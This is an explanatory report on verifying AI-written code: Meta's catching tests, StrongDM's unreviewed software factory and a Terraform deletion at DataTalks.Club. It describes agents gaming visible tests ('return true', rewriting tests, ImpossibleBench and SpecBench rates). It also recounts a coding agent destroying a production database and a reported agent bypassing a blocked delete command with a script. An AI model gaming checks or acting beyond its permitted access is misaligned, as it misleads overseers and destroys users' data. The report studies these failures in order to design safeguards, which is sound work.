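| New code treated as a mutant ("dodgy diff") | 1,621 | 41 | 40 |
| Tests aimed at inferred intent and risks | 811 | 52 | 16 |
| All methods | 22,126 | 231 | 96 |

Inferring the intent produced a candidate catch for 7.9% of the changes it tested, compared with 4.0% for the "dodgy diff" method. The paper's headline result is that the two change-specific methods together produced about four times as many candidates per test as hardening tests that had to add coverage or kill a mutant. They produced about twice as many as hardening tests with no further requirement.

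InfoQ's headline, *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026), presents the fourfold figure as an increase in bugs found, but the figure counts candidates, most of which are false alarms. Becker and colleagues did not compare how many confirmed bugs each method found, and more candidates do not necessarily mean more bugs. In one part of their analysis, the intent-based method produced candidates at a rate of 17% for changes that engineers accepted and 11% for those they rejected or abandoned.

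The evidence on real bugs comes from an earlier period, mid-September to the end of October 2025, when the team messaged 41 engineers. Eight confirmed that the test had found a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. (One passage in the paper gives seven bugs instead of eight.) The other 33 messages were false alarms, so 19.5% concerned a real bug. With so few cases, the long-run share could plausibly be from about 10% to 34%. Most of the figures in the table come from ten days in November, so readers can't use them to calculate how many tests it took to find each confirmed bug.

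Averting four serious failures is still a valuable result for a trial of this size, since billions of people use Meta's systems and the engineers spent a few minutes on each message.

The filters cut the number of candidates that Meta's staff had to examine by about 70%. When they labelled a candidate a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time, but according to a footnote in the paper, this figure means little. Nearly all the candidates were false alarms, so a filter that rejected every one would have done about as well. Becker and colleagues believe the filters discarded no real bugs, though eight confirmed bugs are too few to be sure.

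Meta (2026) states in its public description of the method that the tests "only require human review when a bug is actually caught". But during the trial, staff screened the candidates before contacting anyone, and most of the engineers they contacted had no bug to fix. The trial doesn't show how many bugs the tests missed, which matters more to a company considering dropping human review.

### Why most alarms are false

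Even a fairly good check will produce mostly false alarms if few changes are faulty. Suppose 5 of every 100 changes are faulty, and a check flags 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 3 of the 5 faulty changes and 9.5 of the 95 sound ones, so only 3 of the 12.5 alarms, about a quarter, are real.

In general, if b is the share of changes that are faulty, d the share of faulty changes that the check flags, and f the share of sound changes that it flags, then

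share of alarms that are real = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

In this example, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real more than catching extra faulty changes does. If the check caught every faulty change but still flagged 10% of sound ones, 34% of its alarms would be real. That share would be 76% if the check still caught only 60% of faulty changes but flagged just 1% of sound ones. Testing riskier changes also raises the share. If 20 in 100 changes were faulty, the original check would raise 12 real alarms and 8 false ones, so 60% would be real. This is a good reason for Meta to select high-risk changes before generating any tests.

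By the same numbers, passing the check is only weak evidence that a change is sound. Of the 87.5 changes left unflagged, 2 are faulty, so passing lowers the chance that a change is faulty from 5% to about 2.3%. That is useful, but a company that merged every unflagged change without further checks would still release two of the five faulty ones. If it also rejected every flagged change automatically, it would block nine or ten sound changes to stop three faulty ones.

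Published accuracy figures can be misleading for the same reason. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, tested a similar tool, ORION, on 154 pull requests, half of which had broken existing behaviour. ORION caught 64% of the faulty ones, and 59% of its alarms were real. It also flagged 34 of the 77 sound pull requests (44%). If only 5 in every 100 changes were faulty, the same rates would give about 3 real alarms and 42 false ones, so 7% of alarms would be real.

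But when Fu and colleagues ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests, it raised only 28 alarms. Project maintainers confirmed eight of these as bugs, and a ninth was still under discussion. The false-alarm rate on everyday changes therefore differed from the rate on the benchmark. The detection rate may have differed too, since nobody knows how many bugs ORION missed. A team can learn a check's rates only by trying it on its own code. Fu and colleagues recommend that ORION warn developers without blocking the merge.

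People will tolerate more false alarms if each one takes less time to check. In 2025, Harman and colleagues proposed that at least 80% of alarms should be real, because engineers abandon tools that waste their time. To meet that target, the check in the example would have to flag fewer than 0.8% of sound changes. Becker and colleagues, who include Harman, argue that a much lower share of real alarms is acceptable if each alarm is a simple question. At three minutes each, the 12.5 alarms in the example would take less than 40 minutes per 100 changes, far less than reading all 100 changes would take.

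This argument is convincing as long as engineers think about each question. If the right answer is "yes, expected" three times out of four, some will probably start giving it automatically, much as many reviewers already approve code they only partly understand.

### Deciding whether a difference was intended

A catching test can show that the old and new code behave differently, but not which is right. Suppose the shop's owner had asked for free delivery only on orders above 50. The test with an order of exactly 50 would still fail on the new code, even though the new code would be correct.

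Most differences in behaviour are intended, since people usually change code to change what it does. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) generated tests for 463 pull requests from four Python projects and found differences in 78.2% of them, so asking a person about every difference would mean asking about most changes. For 70 of the pull requests, the researchers had a model compare the differences with the author's description of the change. The model flagged seven as likely bugs. The researchers inspected those seven by hand and confirmed that five were bugs. They did not inspect the other 63, which may contain bugs that the model took for intended changes.

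ORION tries to establish the intent of a change before it generates any tests. For each function that the change affects, a model lists the behaviour that should stay the same and the behaviour that should change. Fu and colleagues give an example from yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos. Its developers had merged a change meant to handle broken Vimeo links. The new code first checked whether a link worked, but it passed the link in a form that the check couldn't read, so it rejected working links too. A test of broken links alone would have missed this. ORION had also listed that working links should download as before, and a test of a working link passed on the old code and failed on the new.

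The quality of these lists depends on the information used to make them. ORION infers intent from the code and the pull request's text, and the first version of Meta's system used only the code, title and summary. If an agent has misunderstood a request, its summary may present the mistake as intended. The original request is more reliable because it comes from the person who wanted the change. For this reason, Becker and colleagues suggest also using task descriptions and discussions between engineers.

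Meta's method leaves the final decision to the engineer responsible for the change, who may not know the answer if an agent wrote the code. But questions about behaviour can also go to people who aren't engineers. For example, whoever sets the shop's delivery prices could say whether an order of exactly 50 should get free delivery, without reading any code.

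## Shipping code that no person reads: StrongDM's software factory

When one of Meta's catching tests fails, an engineer still decides whether the change was a mistake. The security company StrongDM tried to remove this human decision. On 14 July 2025, its co-founder and chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, formed a three-person team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives the team's two rules, which are that people must not write code or review it.

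McCarthy calls the result a software factory. People supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write the code, run it against automated checks and revise it until it passes. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the numbers inside a trained AI model, which engineers don't try to read. The team judges the code only by what it does when it runs.

This approach can't find faults that have no visible effect. Software that copies customers' passwords into a log file can pass every scenario if none of them checks the log. Such faults matter a great deal to StrongDM, which sells tools that control who can reach a company's servers and databases. The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025, when it was building software to manage users' permissions across several connected services. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) calls security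 software the last thing anyone would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code.

McCarthy started the team because models had become better at long coding tasks. Earlier agents accumulated small errors on these tasks until the product stopped working. With the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, long runs began to improve the code instead.

Even so, the agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then they began to take shortcuts. McCarthy's example is `return true`. Suppose a function should decide whether a user may open a file, and the only test checks that an authorised user can. `return true` passes that test, but it also lets everyone else open the file. McCarthy concluded that when tests are stored beside the code, an agent can rewrite them to match the code or write code that does nothing except pass them.

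### How often agents game visible tests

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to check. It is hard to count because solutions that game the tests and correct solutions both pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring the answer 5 where the instructions imply 4. They also told the models to put the instructions first, so any pass meant that the model had gone against its instructions to satisfy a test.

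With one answer altered, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real projects with many files, but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. The higher figure is more worrying because the projects are much closer to a company's everyday work.

Prompt wording made a large difference on some tasks. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 92% to 1%, but another OpenAI model, o3, still gamed 33%. On contradictory tests in the larger projects, GPT-5 gamed 54% with strict instructions and 66% with looser ones. Letting the models stop and ask for a person helped more there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

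Drawing on experience at StrongDM, Chauhan (2026) also recommends in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* that an agent be free to report that no change is needed, because an agent that has to fix a bug may invent one and then repair it.

Newer models still game tests, though less often in some evaluations. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's gaming rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to game them. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These problems differ from the ones in ImpossibleBench, so these rates and ImpossibleBench's don't form a trend.

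A company cares more about tasks that an honest agent can finish. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 such tasks, ranging from a small program that reads a data format to the core of an operating system. Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can see and rerun the first set, which checks features one at a time. The second set is hidden and combines the same features in ways that the specification requires. In a database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

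Nearly every agent got close to full marks on the visible tests. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, depending on the strategy it used to search for a solution. The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines, meaning the agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Letting the agents work longer did not reliably close the gaps, and in some settings it widened the largest ones.

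Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones doesn't by itself show that a model gamed anything. The model may have tried and failed to make the features work together, as human programmers often do. The practical result is the same for a company that reads no code, because the visible tests made the software look much better than it was.

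### Scenarios the coding agent cannot see

StrongDM's first response was to replace many of its tests with scenarios. A scenario describes a user's task from beginning to end, and the team often stores it outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't read or edit it. McCarthy compares these scenarios to a holdout set in machine learning, which is data that researchers keep out of training to test whether a model has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples. According to Willison, the idea also draws on testing expert Cem Kaner's 2003 writing about scenario testing.

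In a scenario for permission software, a contractor might join a project, get access to a folder of financial records, leave on Friday and try to open the folder on Monday. The function that always returns true would fail, and the agent couldn't make it pass by rewriting the scenario. The scenario also tests several features together, which is where the agents in SpecBench did worst.

Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful gaming in ImpossibleBench, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent that can't see an altered test can't know which wrong answer would pass. Hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on the original, unaltered tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find errors in their code. StrongDM needs its agents to learn from failures, so it feeds the results back to them.

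This feedback weakens the holdout. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that feeds "a sample of the output" back into the inputs and runs until the holdout scenarios pass and keep passing. Researchers normally use a holdout set once, at the end. If agents revise the code each time a scenario fails, they gradually fit the code to the scenarios, even though they never read them. An agent that learns the contractor could still open the folder on Monday can write a special rule for contractors and leave the same fault in place for employees.

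Repeated attempts also give bad code more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing the whole set of scenarios, because the fault shows up only in some runs. If the agents submit 20 such versions in turn, the chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

StrongDM's requirement that scenarios keep passing reduces this risk, because a version that passed by luck will probably fail later. But the requirement doesn't help with code that an agent has fitted to the scenarios. The usual remedy is a second set of scenarios that nobody uses for feedback. The team runs this set once before a release. If the software fails, the team moves those scenarios into the ordinary set and writes new ones, so it has to keep writing scenarios for as long as the product changes.

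McCarthy's account includes a picture of an interface for curating "synthetic" scenarios, so models probably drafted at least some of the scenarios. A scenario hidden from the coding agent can still contain the same misunderstanding as the agent's code if a similar model wrote the scenario.

### Working copies of Slack and Okta

Scenarios about permissions involve other companies' services. The contractor might log in through Okta, which manages employees' logins, then ask for access in the chat program Slack and open a file in Google Drive. Running thousands of such scenarios on the real services would be slow and expensive, and the services might block the traffic as abuse.

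StrongDM's second response was therefore to build digital twins, working imitations of outside services. It made twins of Okta, Slack, the task tracker Jira, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the twins, repeat a run under identical conditions, and test failures that would be too dangerous to cause on a live service. For example, the team could shut down the imitation Okta halfway through removing a contractor's access and see whether the contractor can still get in.

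Agents also built the twins. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's full public API documentation, which describes the requests other programs can send the service. The agent then wrote a program that answered those requests, and the team could have the agent add a simple user interface.

Taylor later said that his team made the twins more accurate by requiring each one to work with the most popular client libraries for the service it imitated. Client libraries, which are available for many services, are ready-made code that programmers download to send requests to a service. They are a valuable check because they already worked with the real service, so they don't depend on the agent's reading of the documentation. StrongDM then compares the twin with the live service until it stops finding differences.

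A twin can still copy only the behaviour that somebody has documented or observed. Suppose the online shop makes a twin of its payment provider. According to the documentation, the provider ignores repeated refund requests, so the twin does too, but the real provider recognises repeats only for the first 24 hours. If the shop's code retries a refund two days later, the twin ignores the second request and the scenario passes, but the real provider pays the customer twice. Comparing the twin with the provider would reveal this only if someone thought to wait more than a day between requests. The provider can also change its service at any time, and Chauhan lists twins slowly drifting from the real service as one way a factory can fail. Even if a team repeats the comparison every week, it may be testing against an outdated copy in between.

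Twins can also look artificial. In Willison's screenshot of the Slack twin, channels have names like "channel-0003", and about nine simulated employees post nearly identical introductions within 80 seconds. Some of StrongDM's software contains agents, and an agent that recognises a test may act more carefully than it would with real customers.

### What a satisfaction score measures

Software that contains agents may respond differently each time it runs, so the same scenario can pass on one run and fail on the next. StrongDM's third response was to replace a single pass or fail for the whole product with a measure McCarthy calls satisfaction, which is the share of all observed runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user. A language model often judges the runs, because no simple rule can decide whether, for example, a chat assistant answered a request for access sensibly.

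An average of this kind gives every failure the same weight, whether a former contractor opens the financial records or the software words a message badly. A score of 99% could therefore be excellent or alarming, depending on the other 1%. For the worst outcomes, a fixed rule is safer than an average. To check the contractor's access on Monday, a script can try to open the folder and fail the release if the folder opens, without needing a judge's opinion.

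The number of runs limits what even a perfect score can prove. The formula for property-based tests applies here too. If the software fails in a share p of runs, the probability that 300 independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So if 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. With twins, StrongDM could do that many in about an hour.

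But the runs have to be independent, and they should resemble what customers do. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and a fault either always appears in a scenario or never does. The repeats then add no information, so the team has only 30 observations and the upper bound is about 10%. To lower it, the team would need to test more varied scenarios.

The judge adds errors of its own. Suppose the software truly satisfies the user in 90% of runs, and the judge passes 98% of the good runs and 30% of the bad ones. The measured score is

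0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.912

or 91.2%. More runs won't correct this. With 1,000 independent runs, the margin of error is about 1.8 points either way, and with 100,000 it shrinks to 0.2 points, but the estimate still centres on 91.2%. To correct the score, the team needs people to label a sample of runs as good or bad and count how often the judge agrees. If the judge passes a share g of good runs and b of bad ones, then

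true satisfaction = (measured score − b) / (g − b)

Here that gives (0.912 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30), which is 90% again.

The 30% figure is an assumption, and it may be generous to the judge. Zhong and colleagues also had models look for gaming in solutions known to have gamed the tests. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases in short problems but only 42% to 65% in larger projects, where they missed 35% to 58%. Spotting a gamed test is a different task from judging whether a user would be satisfied, but these results are a reason to measure a judge's errors before relying on its scores.

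The table shows how both results weaken as the judge misses more failures. The middle column assumes that true satisfaction is 90% and that the judge passes 98% of good runs. The last column assumes 300 independent runs with no confirmed failure after people dismiss any false alarms.

| Bad runs that the judge passes | Measured satisfaction | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.2% | 1.0% |
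| 30% | 91.2% | 1.4% |
| 58% | 94.0% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 98.2% | none |

### When the builder and the judge share a blind spot

The lower rows of the table describe a judge that tends to miss the faults the coding model makes. This is the central technical objection in Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, an essay mainly about who is liable for unreviewed code. A human tester is useful partly because they make different assumptions from the programmer. When similar models write and judge the code, their assumptions differ less, and both may overlook the same fault. The essay does not measure how often this happens.

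The objection is stronger for some faults than for others. The judge examines the running software rather than the code, so it can notice the effects of a mistake that it would have missed in the code. If the software loads only the first of two pages of users, half the users are missing, and any competent judge can see that. A shared misunderstanding is much harder to catch. Suppose the specification requires the software to remove an employee's access when the employee leaves. The coding model interprets this as blocking the employee's login, and leaves active the access keys that the employee's scripts use. The judge interprets the requirement the same way, so it passes the run when the login fails, even though the scripts can still copy files.

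The factory's feedback loop makes the remaining faults harder for the judge to see. Go back to the software with 90% satisfaction, whose judge passes 30% of bad runs. Of every 100 runs, 10 are bad, and the judge catches 7 of them. Suppose the judge consistently catches some kinds of fault and consistently misses others, and the agents repair everything it catches. True satisfaction rises to 97%, a real improvement. But the judge now passes all of the remaining bad runs, so the measured score is

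0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.981

If the team corrects this score with the old figure of 30%, it gets slightly more than 100%. The team might conclude that it has eliminated every fault, even though 3% of runs still fail and the judge can't detect any of them. To find out that the judge's miss rate had changed, the team would need people to label a new sample of runs, including runs that the judge passed.

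The twins can share the blind spot too. If one agent misreads the payment provider's documentation when building the twin, and another makes the same mistake when writing the shop's code, the code will work with the twin even though both are wrong. Taylor's use of client libraries and the comparison with the live service are the strongest parts of StrongDM's method because their evidence comes from outside the models. The closest equivalents for the judge are labels from people, fixed rules about outcomes such as who can open a file, and complaints from real customers. A judging model from another company may help, but a team would have to measure how often it misses the same faults.

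### The factory after February 2026

Delinea, which sells software for controlling access by people and machines, completed its purchase of StrongDM within a month of McCarthy's account. Ordman (2026) announced the completion on 5 March in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*. McCarthy has since left. An undated speaker biography on Sched describes McCarthy as the founder and chief executive of Diffusion, which works on software factories for "high-consequence settings". This is probably the same Diffusion that offers, in *Build your company's software factory*, to build factories for large companies with the help of their own experts.

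At least one of the factory's products, StrongDM ID, is still in use. StrongDM's *Products* lists three: CXDB, which stores records of agents' work; Attractor, a coding agent; and StrongDM ID, which gives people, programs and agents identities that other systems can check. On 19 March, Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced that it and Delinea were combining their products, including StrongDM ID, to prove that a verified person had authorised an agent's actions. If the team kept to its rules, no person reviewed StrongDM ID's code.

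The sale is weak evidence about the quality of the factory's code. StrongDM had sold security products for years before the team existed, and Chauhan recalls that when the team presented its methods, the company's other engineers first asked whether they would work on the main codebase. This suggests that the factory did not write most of the company's code.

Neither McCarthy's account nor Chauhan's essay from three months later gives defect counts or a comparison with code that people had reviewed. The team worked fast. By October 2025, three months after it started, it had shown Willison working demonstrations of its coding agent, its twins of about half a dozen services and a swarm of simulated users. But a customer judging the rule against review would want to know how many faults reached users, how serious they were, and how the figures compared with those of StrongDM's other teams.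 StrongDM has published the roughly 32,000 lines of code in CXDB, so outsiders can at least examine that.

The cost is clearer. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens has room to improve its factory. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price. Adding this to the $15,000 a month that Roy assumed for an engineer's time in the Kitchen Loop would more than double the cost of each engineer. The factory would have to raise output, or reduce the harm from faults, enough to offset the added cost.

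Chauhan advises other companies to start with one narrow, tedious job, such as updating outside libraries or fixing one kind of bug, which is more cautious than the February rules. A colleague of Chauhan's named one such pipeline "The Exterminator". It first decides whether a bug report deserves a fix and then tries to reproduce the bug. If it can't, it stops and leaves a note about what it tried. If it can, an agent edits the code and repeats the reproduction after each edit until the bug no longer appears. The pipeline then opens a pull request with the evidence attached. The check has to fail on the old code and pass on the new, which is the reverse of a catching test.

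Chauhan also prefers a mixed system, in which routine changes go through automatically and risky ones wait for a person. Reviewers shouldn't need to read every line, because the evidence lets them concentrate on whether the change does the right thing. Chauhan warns that the queue can still fill up with pull requests that "nobody really read".

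## Infrastructure defined in files: the DataTalks.Club deletion

An online shop depends on servers, networks, databases and access permissions as well as its own code, and a bad change to any of them can take the shop offline. Administrators used to make these changes by hand, on a cloud provider's website or by typing commands on a server, and often left no record. With infrastructure as code, they instead describe the resources in versioned files, and a tool creates the resources from those files. Because the files are text, an agent can edit them and open a pull request, and a pipeline can check the edit before it takes effect.

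### Files, state, plan and apply

Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is one of the most widely used tools of this kind. Its users write configuration files that describe the result they want. A shortened entry for the shop's database might look like this:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  engine            = "postgres"
  allocated_storage = 100
}
```

The entry means that a PostgreSQL database with 100 gigabytes of storage should exist on Amazon Web Services (AWS). It doesn't list the steps for creating one.

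Terraform also needs a record of which real database the name `orders` refers to, and it keeps that record in a state file. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a state file that links a server called `foo` in the configuration to the AWS server with the ID `i-abcd1234`. Early prototypes used labels on the resources instead of a state file, but some resources and cloud providers don't support labels.

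Before changing anything, Terraform makes a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it looks up the current settings of the resources it manages, compares them with the configuration, and lists the actions that would remove the differences. The apply step then carries out those actions. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* gives the rules, which come down to a comparison of the configuration with the state file:

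| In the configuration | In the state file | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create the resource |
| No | Yes | Destroy the resource |
| Yes, with different settings | Yes | Update the resource, or destroy and re-create it if the provider can't update it |

A resource that exists on AWS but is missing from the state file has no row in this table. If the state file is empty, Terraform will try to create everything again. The command `terraform destroy` removes every resource listed in the state file, so running it with the wrong file removes the wrong resources.

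### Replacing servers instead of editing them

Many teams combine Terraform with immutable infrastructure, the practice of replacing a running component with a newly built version instead of editing it in place. Suppose the shop's web servers need a security update. If an administrator logs in to each server to install it, one server might be offline that day, and another might contain an old manual fix that conflicts with it. With immutable infrastructure, the pipeline builds a new server image, a complete copy of the operating system and the shop's software. It tests the image, starts new servers from it, moves customers to them and shuts the old ones down.

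A person or a program can inspect such a change in advance, because the version history shows how image 42 differs from image 41. The same image runs in the test environment and in production, so test results are more likely to hold for customers. If image 42 is faulty, the pipeline starts servers from image 41 again, and nobody has to work out which edits to undo.

Stored data is the exception, because the configuration describes the size and settings of the orders database but doesn't contain the orders. Customers won't notice if Terraform destroys a web server and builds an identical one, but if it replaces the database, the shop gets an empty one. This can happen without anyone asking for a deletion, because some settings can't be changed on an existing resource. When someone edits one of these settings in the configuration, Terraform by default destroys the old resource before creating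 its replacement. An option reverses the order, but the new database still starts empty unless someone has arranged to copy the data.

### How an agent deleted the course platform

On the night of 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online teaching community. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and added some details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The community's course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew the platform well.

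Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a second website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate. He overruled it and added the site to the course platform's Terraform project so that both could use one private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. A separate project would probably have prevented the accident, because its configuration would have described only the five or six resources the new site needed and its state file would not have listed the course database.

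The next problem was a missing state file. Terraform stores the file on the user's computer by default, and HashiCorp's *State* warns that users risk losing it. Grigorev had recently changed computers and believed his state file was in online storage, but it was still on the old machine. On the new computer, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, so it planned to create about a hundred resources. Remote state, which keeps the file in shared online storage, would have prevented this. A pipeline could also have rejected the plan with a simple rule, such as a limit of 20 new resources per change.

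Grigorev noticed the number, but the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests and had already begun to apply the plan. By the time he stopped the agent, it had created some duplicate resources. Terraform normally shows the plan and waits for approval before applying it, which would have given him time to stop it. Claude Code lets users decide when it must ask permission, but some programmers prefer to let it act alone because this saves time (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*).

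He then asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he recalled telling it not to touch production and to show him the list first. This part of the cleanup seems to have gone as intended, but only the prompt protected the production resources, since the agent's credentials allowed it to delete them too. Credentials without that permission would have enforced the instruction and prevented the later deletion of production resources.

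Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, moved the archive to his new computer and told the agent about it so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice the agent unpack the archive into the working folder. This replaced the temporary state file, which listed the duplicates, with the older one, which listed the production infrastructure. If Grigorev had stored the state remotely, he would have had no archive to move, and the agent would have had no local state file to overwrite.

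Some duplicates were hard to delete individually, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been a good idea before the agent unpacked the archive, when the state file contained only what the interrupted run had created. With the older file in place, the command removed the production database, the private network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the platform. Grigorev saw the proposal, found it logical and didn't intervene. A destroy plan would have listed the production database by name, so either a person reading it or an automatic rule against deleting production databases could have stopped the command. Deletion protection on the database would have kept the data even if both had failed.

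### Getting the data back

Grigorev stayed calm at first because AWS backed up the database at 2 a.m. every night. But the backups had disappeared along with the database. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, whoever deletes a database chooses whether to keep its automated backups and whether to take a final snapshot. AWS never deletes manual snapshots along with the database. Terraform deletes the automated backups by default, and GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* proposes reversing that default in GitLab's own tools in case Terraform deletes a database by mistake. Keeping the automated backups would have let Grigorev restore the database himself. A final snapshot is better still, because retained automated backups eventually expire.

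He paid for higher-level support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff found a copy of the backup that he couldn't see and made it available to him about 24 hours after the deletion. The table of course answers contained 1,943,200 rows. AWS's deletion guide says recovery might be possible for up to six days, but AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* page says deleted automated backups can't be recovered, so a company shouldn't rely on getting the same help.

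While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers from his Terraform files fairly quickly and merged several load balancers into one. But he could recreate only an empty database from those files.

Since then, Grigorev has reviewed every plan and run every Terraform command himself. This is a return to human review, but a plan takes far less time to read than code because it is a list of resources and actions, and a hundred unexpected creations are easy to spot. A person can still approve a harmful command believing it to be harmless, as he did late that evening, so safeguards that work after a mistaken approval matter more than the approval itself.

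### A rule that rejects the deletion

Policy as code means machine-enforced rules that reject a change. For Terraform, the rules usually examine the plan, because it shows what will happen to each resource however the agent edited the files. Terraform can export a plan in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* describes the contents, which include each resource's type, its planned actions and its settings before and after the change. A rule against deleting production databases could look like this in pseudocode:

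```
for each item in plan.resource_changes:
    if item.type is not a database type:
        skip to the next item
    if "delete" is not in item.change.actions:
        skip to the next item
    if item.change.before.tags.environment == "development":
        skip to the next item
    reject the plan: "would delete production database " + item.address
```

The second test also catches replacements, since the plan records a replacement as a deletion plus a creation. The third test uses the label the database had before the change, so an agent can't relabel a production database and delete it in the same plan. A database with no label counts as production. The agent could still change the label in one plan and delete the database in the next, so the company needs a second rule that sends any label change to a person.

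According to BTP Automation Scenarios, Terraform's command-line program has no built-in way to enforce such rules, so a company has to add one to its pipeline. A common choice is Open Policy Agent, a free program that checks structured data against written rules. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, also runs rules for its customers. InfoQ's *Terraform Introduces tfpolicy, an HCL-based Policy-as-Code Framework* (2026) reports that HashiCorp has released a public beta of a system that lets teams write rules in the same language as their Terraform files.

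Policies can also approve changes. An example policy in an Open Policy Agent tutorial computes a blast-radius score for each plan. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Deleting an auto-scaling group, a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, adds 100. Plans that score below 30 and don't touch access permissions need no human approval. A plan to create a hundred servers would score 100 and need human approval.

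However, the tutorial's policy counts only the resource types it lists, and databases aren't among them. A plan whose only action was to delete the production database would score zero and pass. The tutorial is a teaching example, but a real policy can have the same gap, because whoever writes it has to think of every resource type that matters. It is safer to send changes to unlisted types to a person than to score them zero.

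Someone must also be able to override a rule when a deletion is intended. HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* describes several levels of enforcement, from warning only to always stopping the run. For Open Policy Agent rules, even the "mandatory" level lets anyone with a certain permission override a failure. An agent shouldn't have that permission or be able to edit the rules.

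None of this would have helped Grigorev, because the agent ran Terraform on his computer with production credentials, and pipeline rules apply only to plans that go through the pipeline. A company that relies on policies should therefore give production credentials only to the pipeline. The company can sometimes prove mathematically that its access rules deny an agent a particular action. But an agent that finds a stray credential can still use it to send commands directly to the cloud provider, as one did at PocketOS.

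Blocking particular commands is weaker than limiting access. In his interview with Rootly, Grigorev recalled a social media post about OpenAI's Codex, which wrote a Python script to delete files after a rule stopped it from running the usual delete command. The story is second-hand, but a program can delete a file in many ways, so blocking one command doesn't prevent deletion. Grigorev concluded that an agent working on a test system should have no access to the production database.

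### Deletion protection, remote state and separate backups

Deletion protection is a setting on the database itself. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) explains that when the setting is on, AWS refuses to delete the database, whether the request comes from the website, the command line or another program, so it works even when a command bypasses the pipeline. AWS turns it on by default for databases created on its website, but it is off by default in Terraform, according to OpenFabr's copy of the documentation for Terraform's AWS resources. A database that an agent creates through Terraform may therefore have less protection than one that a person creates on the website.

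Terraform has a similar setting, `prevent_destroy`, which makes it reject any plan that would destroy the resource it is set on. It would have blocked `terraform destroy` if Grigorev's configuration had included it. But the setting is part of the database's entry in the configuration, so an agent that removes the whole entry also removes the protection, and the next `terraform apply` destroys the database. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Prevent_destroy with apply*, a participant explains that only a policy in an outside system can reliably prevent destruction.

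Grigorev turned on both settings. He acknowledges that someone can still turn them off from the command line, but doing so takes a separate, deliberate step. A company can strengthen the protection by denying its agents permission to turn the settings off.

He also moved the state file to S3, AWS's online storage service. Remote state gives every person and agent the same record, but it creates a new risk. If two of them run Terraform at once, both runs may start from the same version of the file, and the later one may overwrite what the earlier one recorded. A lock prevents this by allowing only one run at a time. The lock is off by default in S3, and HashiCorp's guide to storing state in S3 gives the setting that turns it on. The guide also strongly recommends keeping earlier versions of the state file so that a team can recover from mistakes. A lock wouldn't have helped on 26 February,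 when only one agent was running, but it matters for companies that run many agents in parallel.

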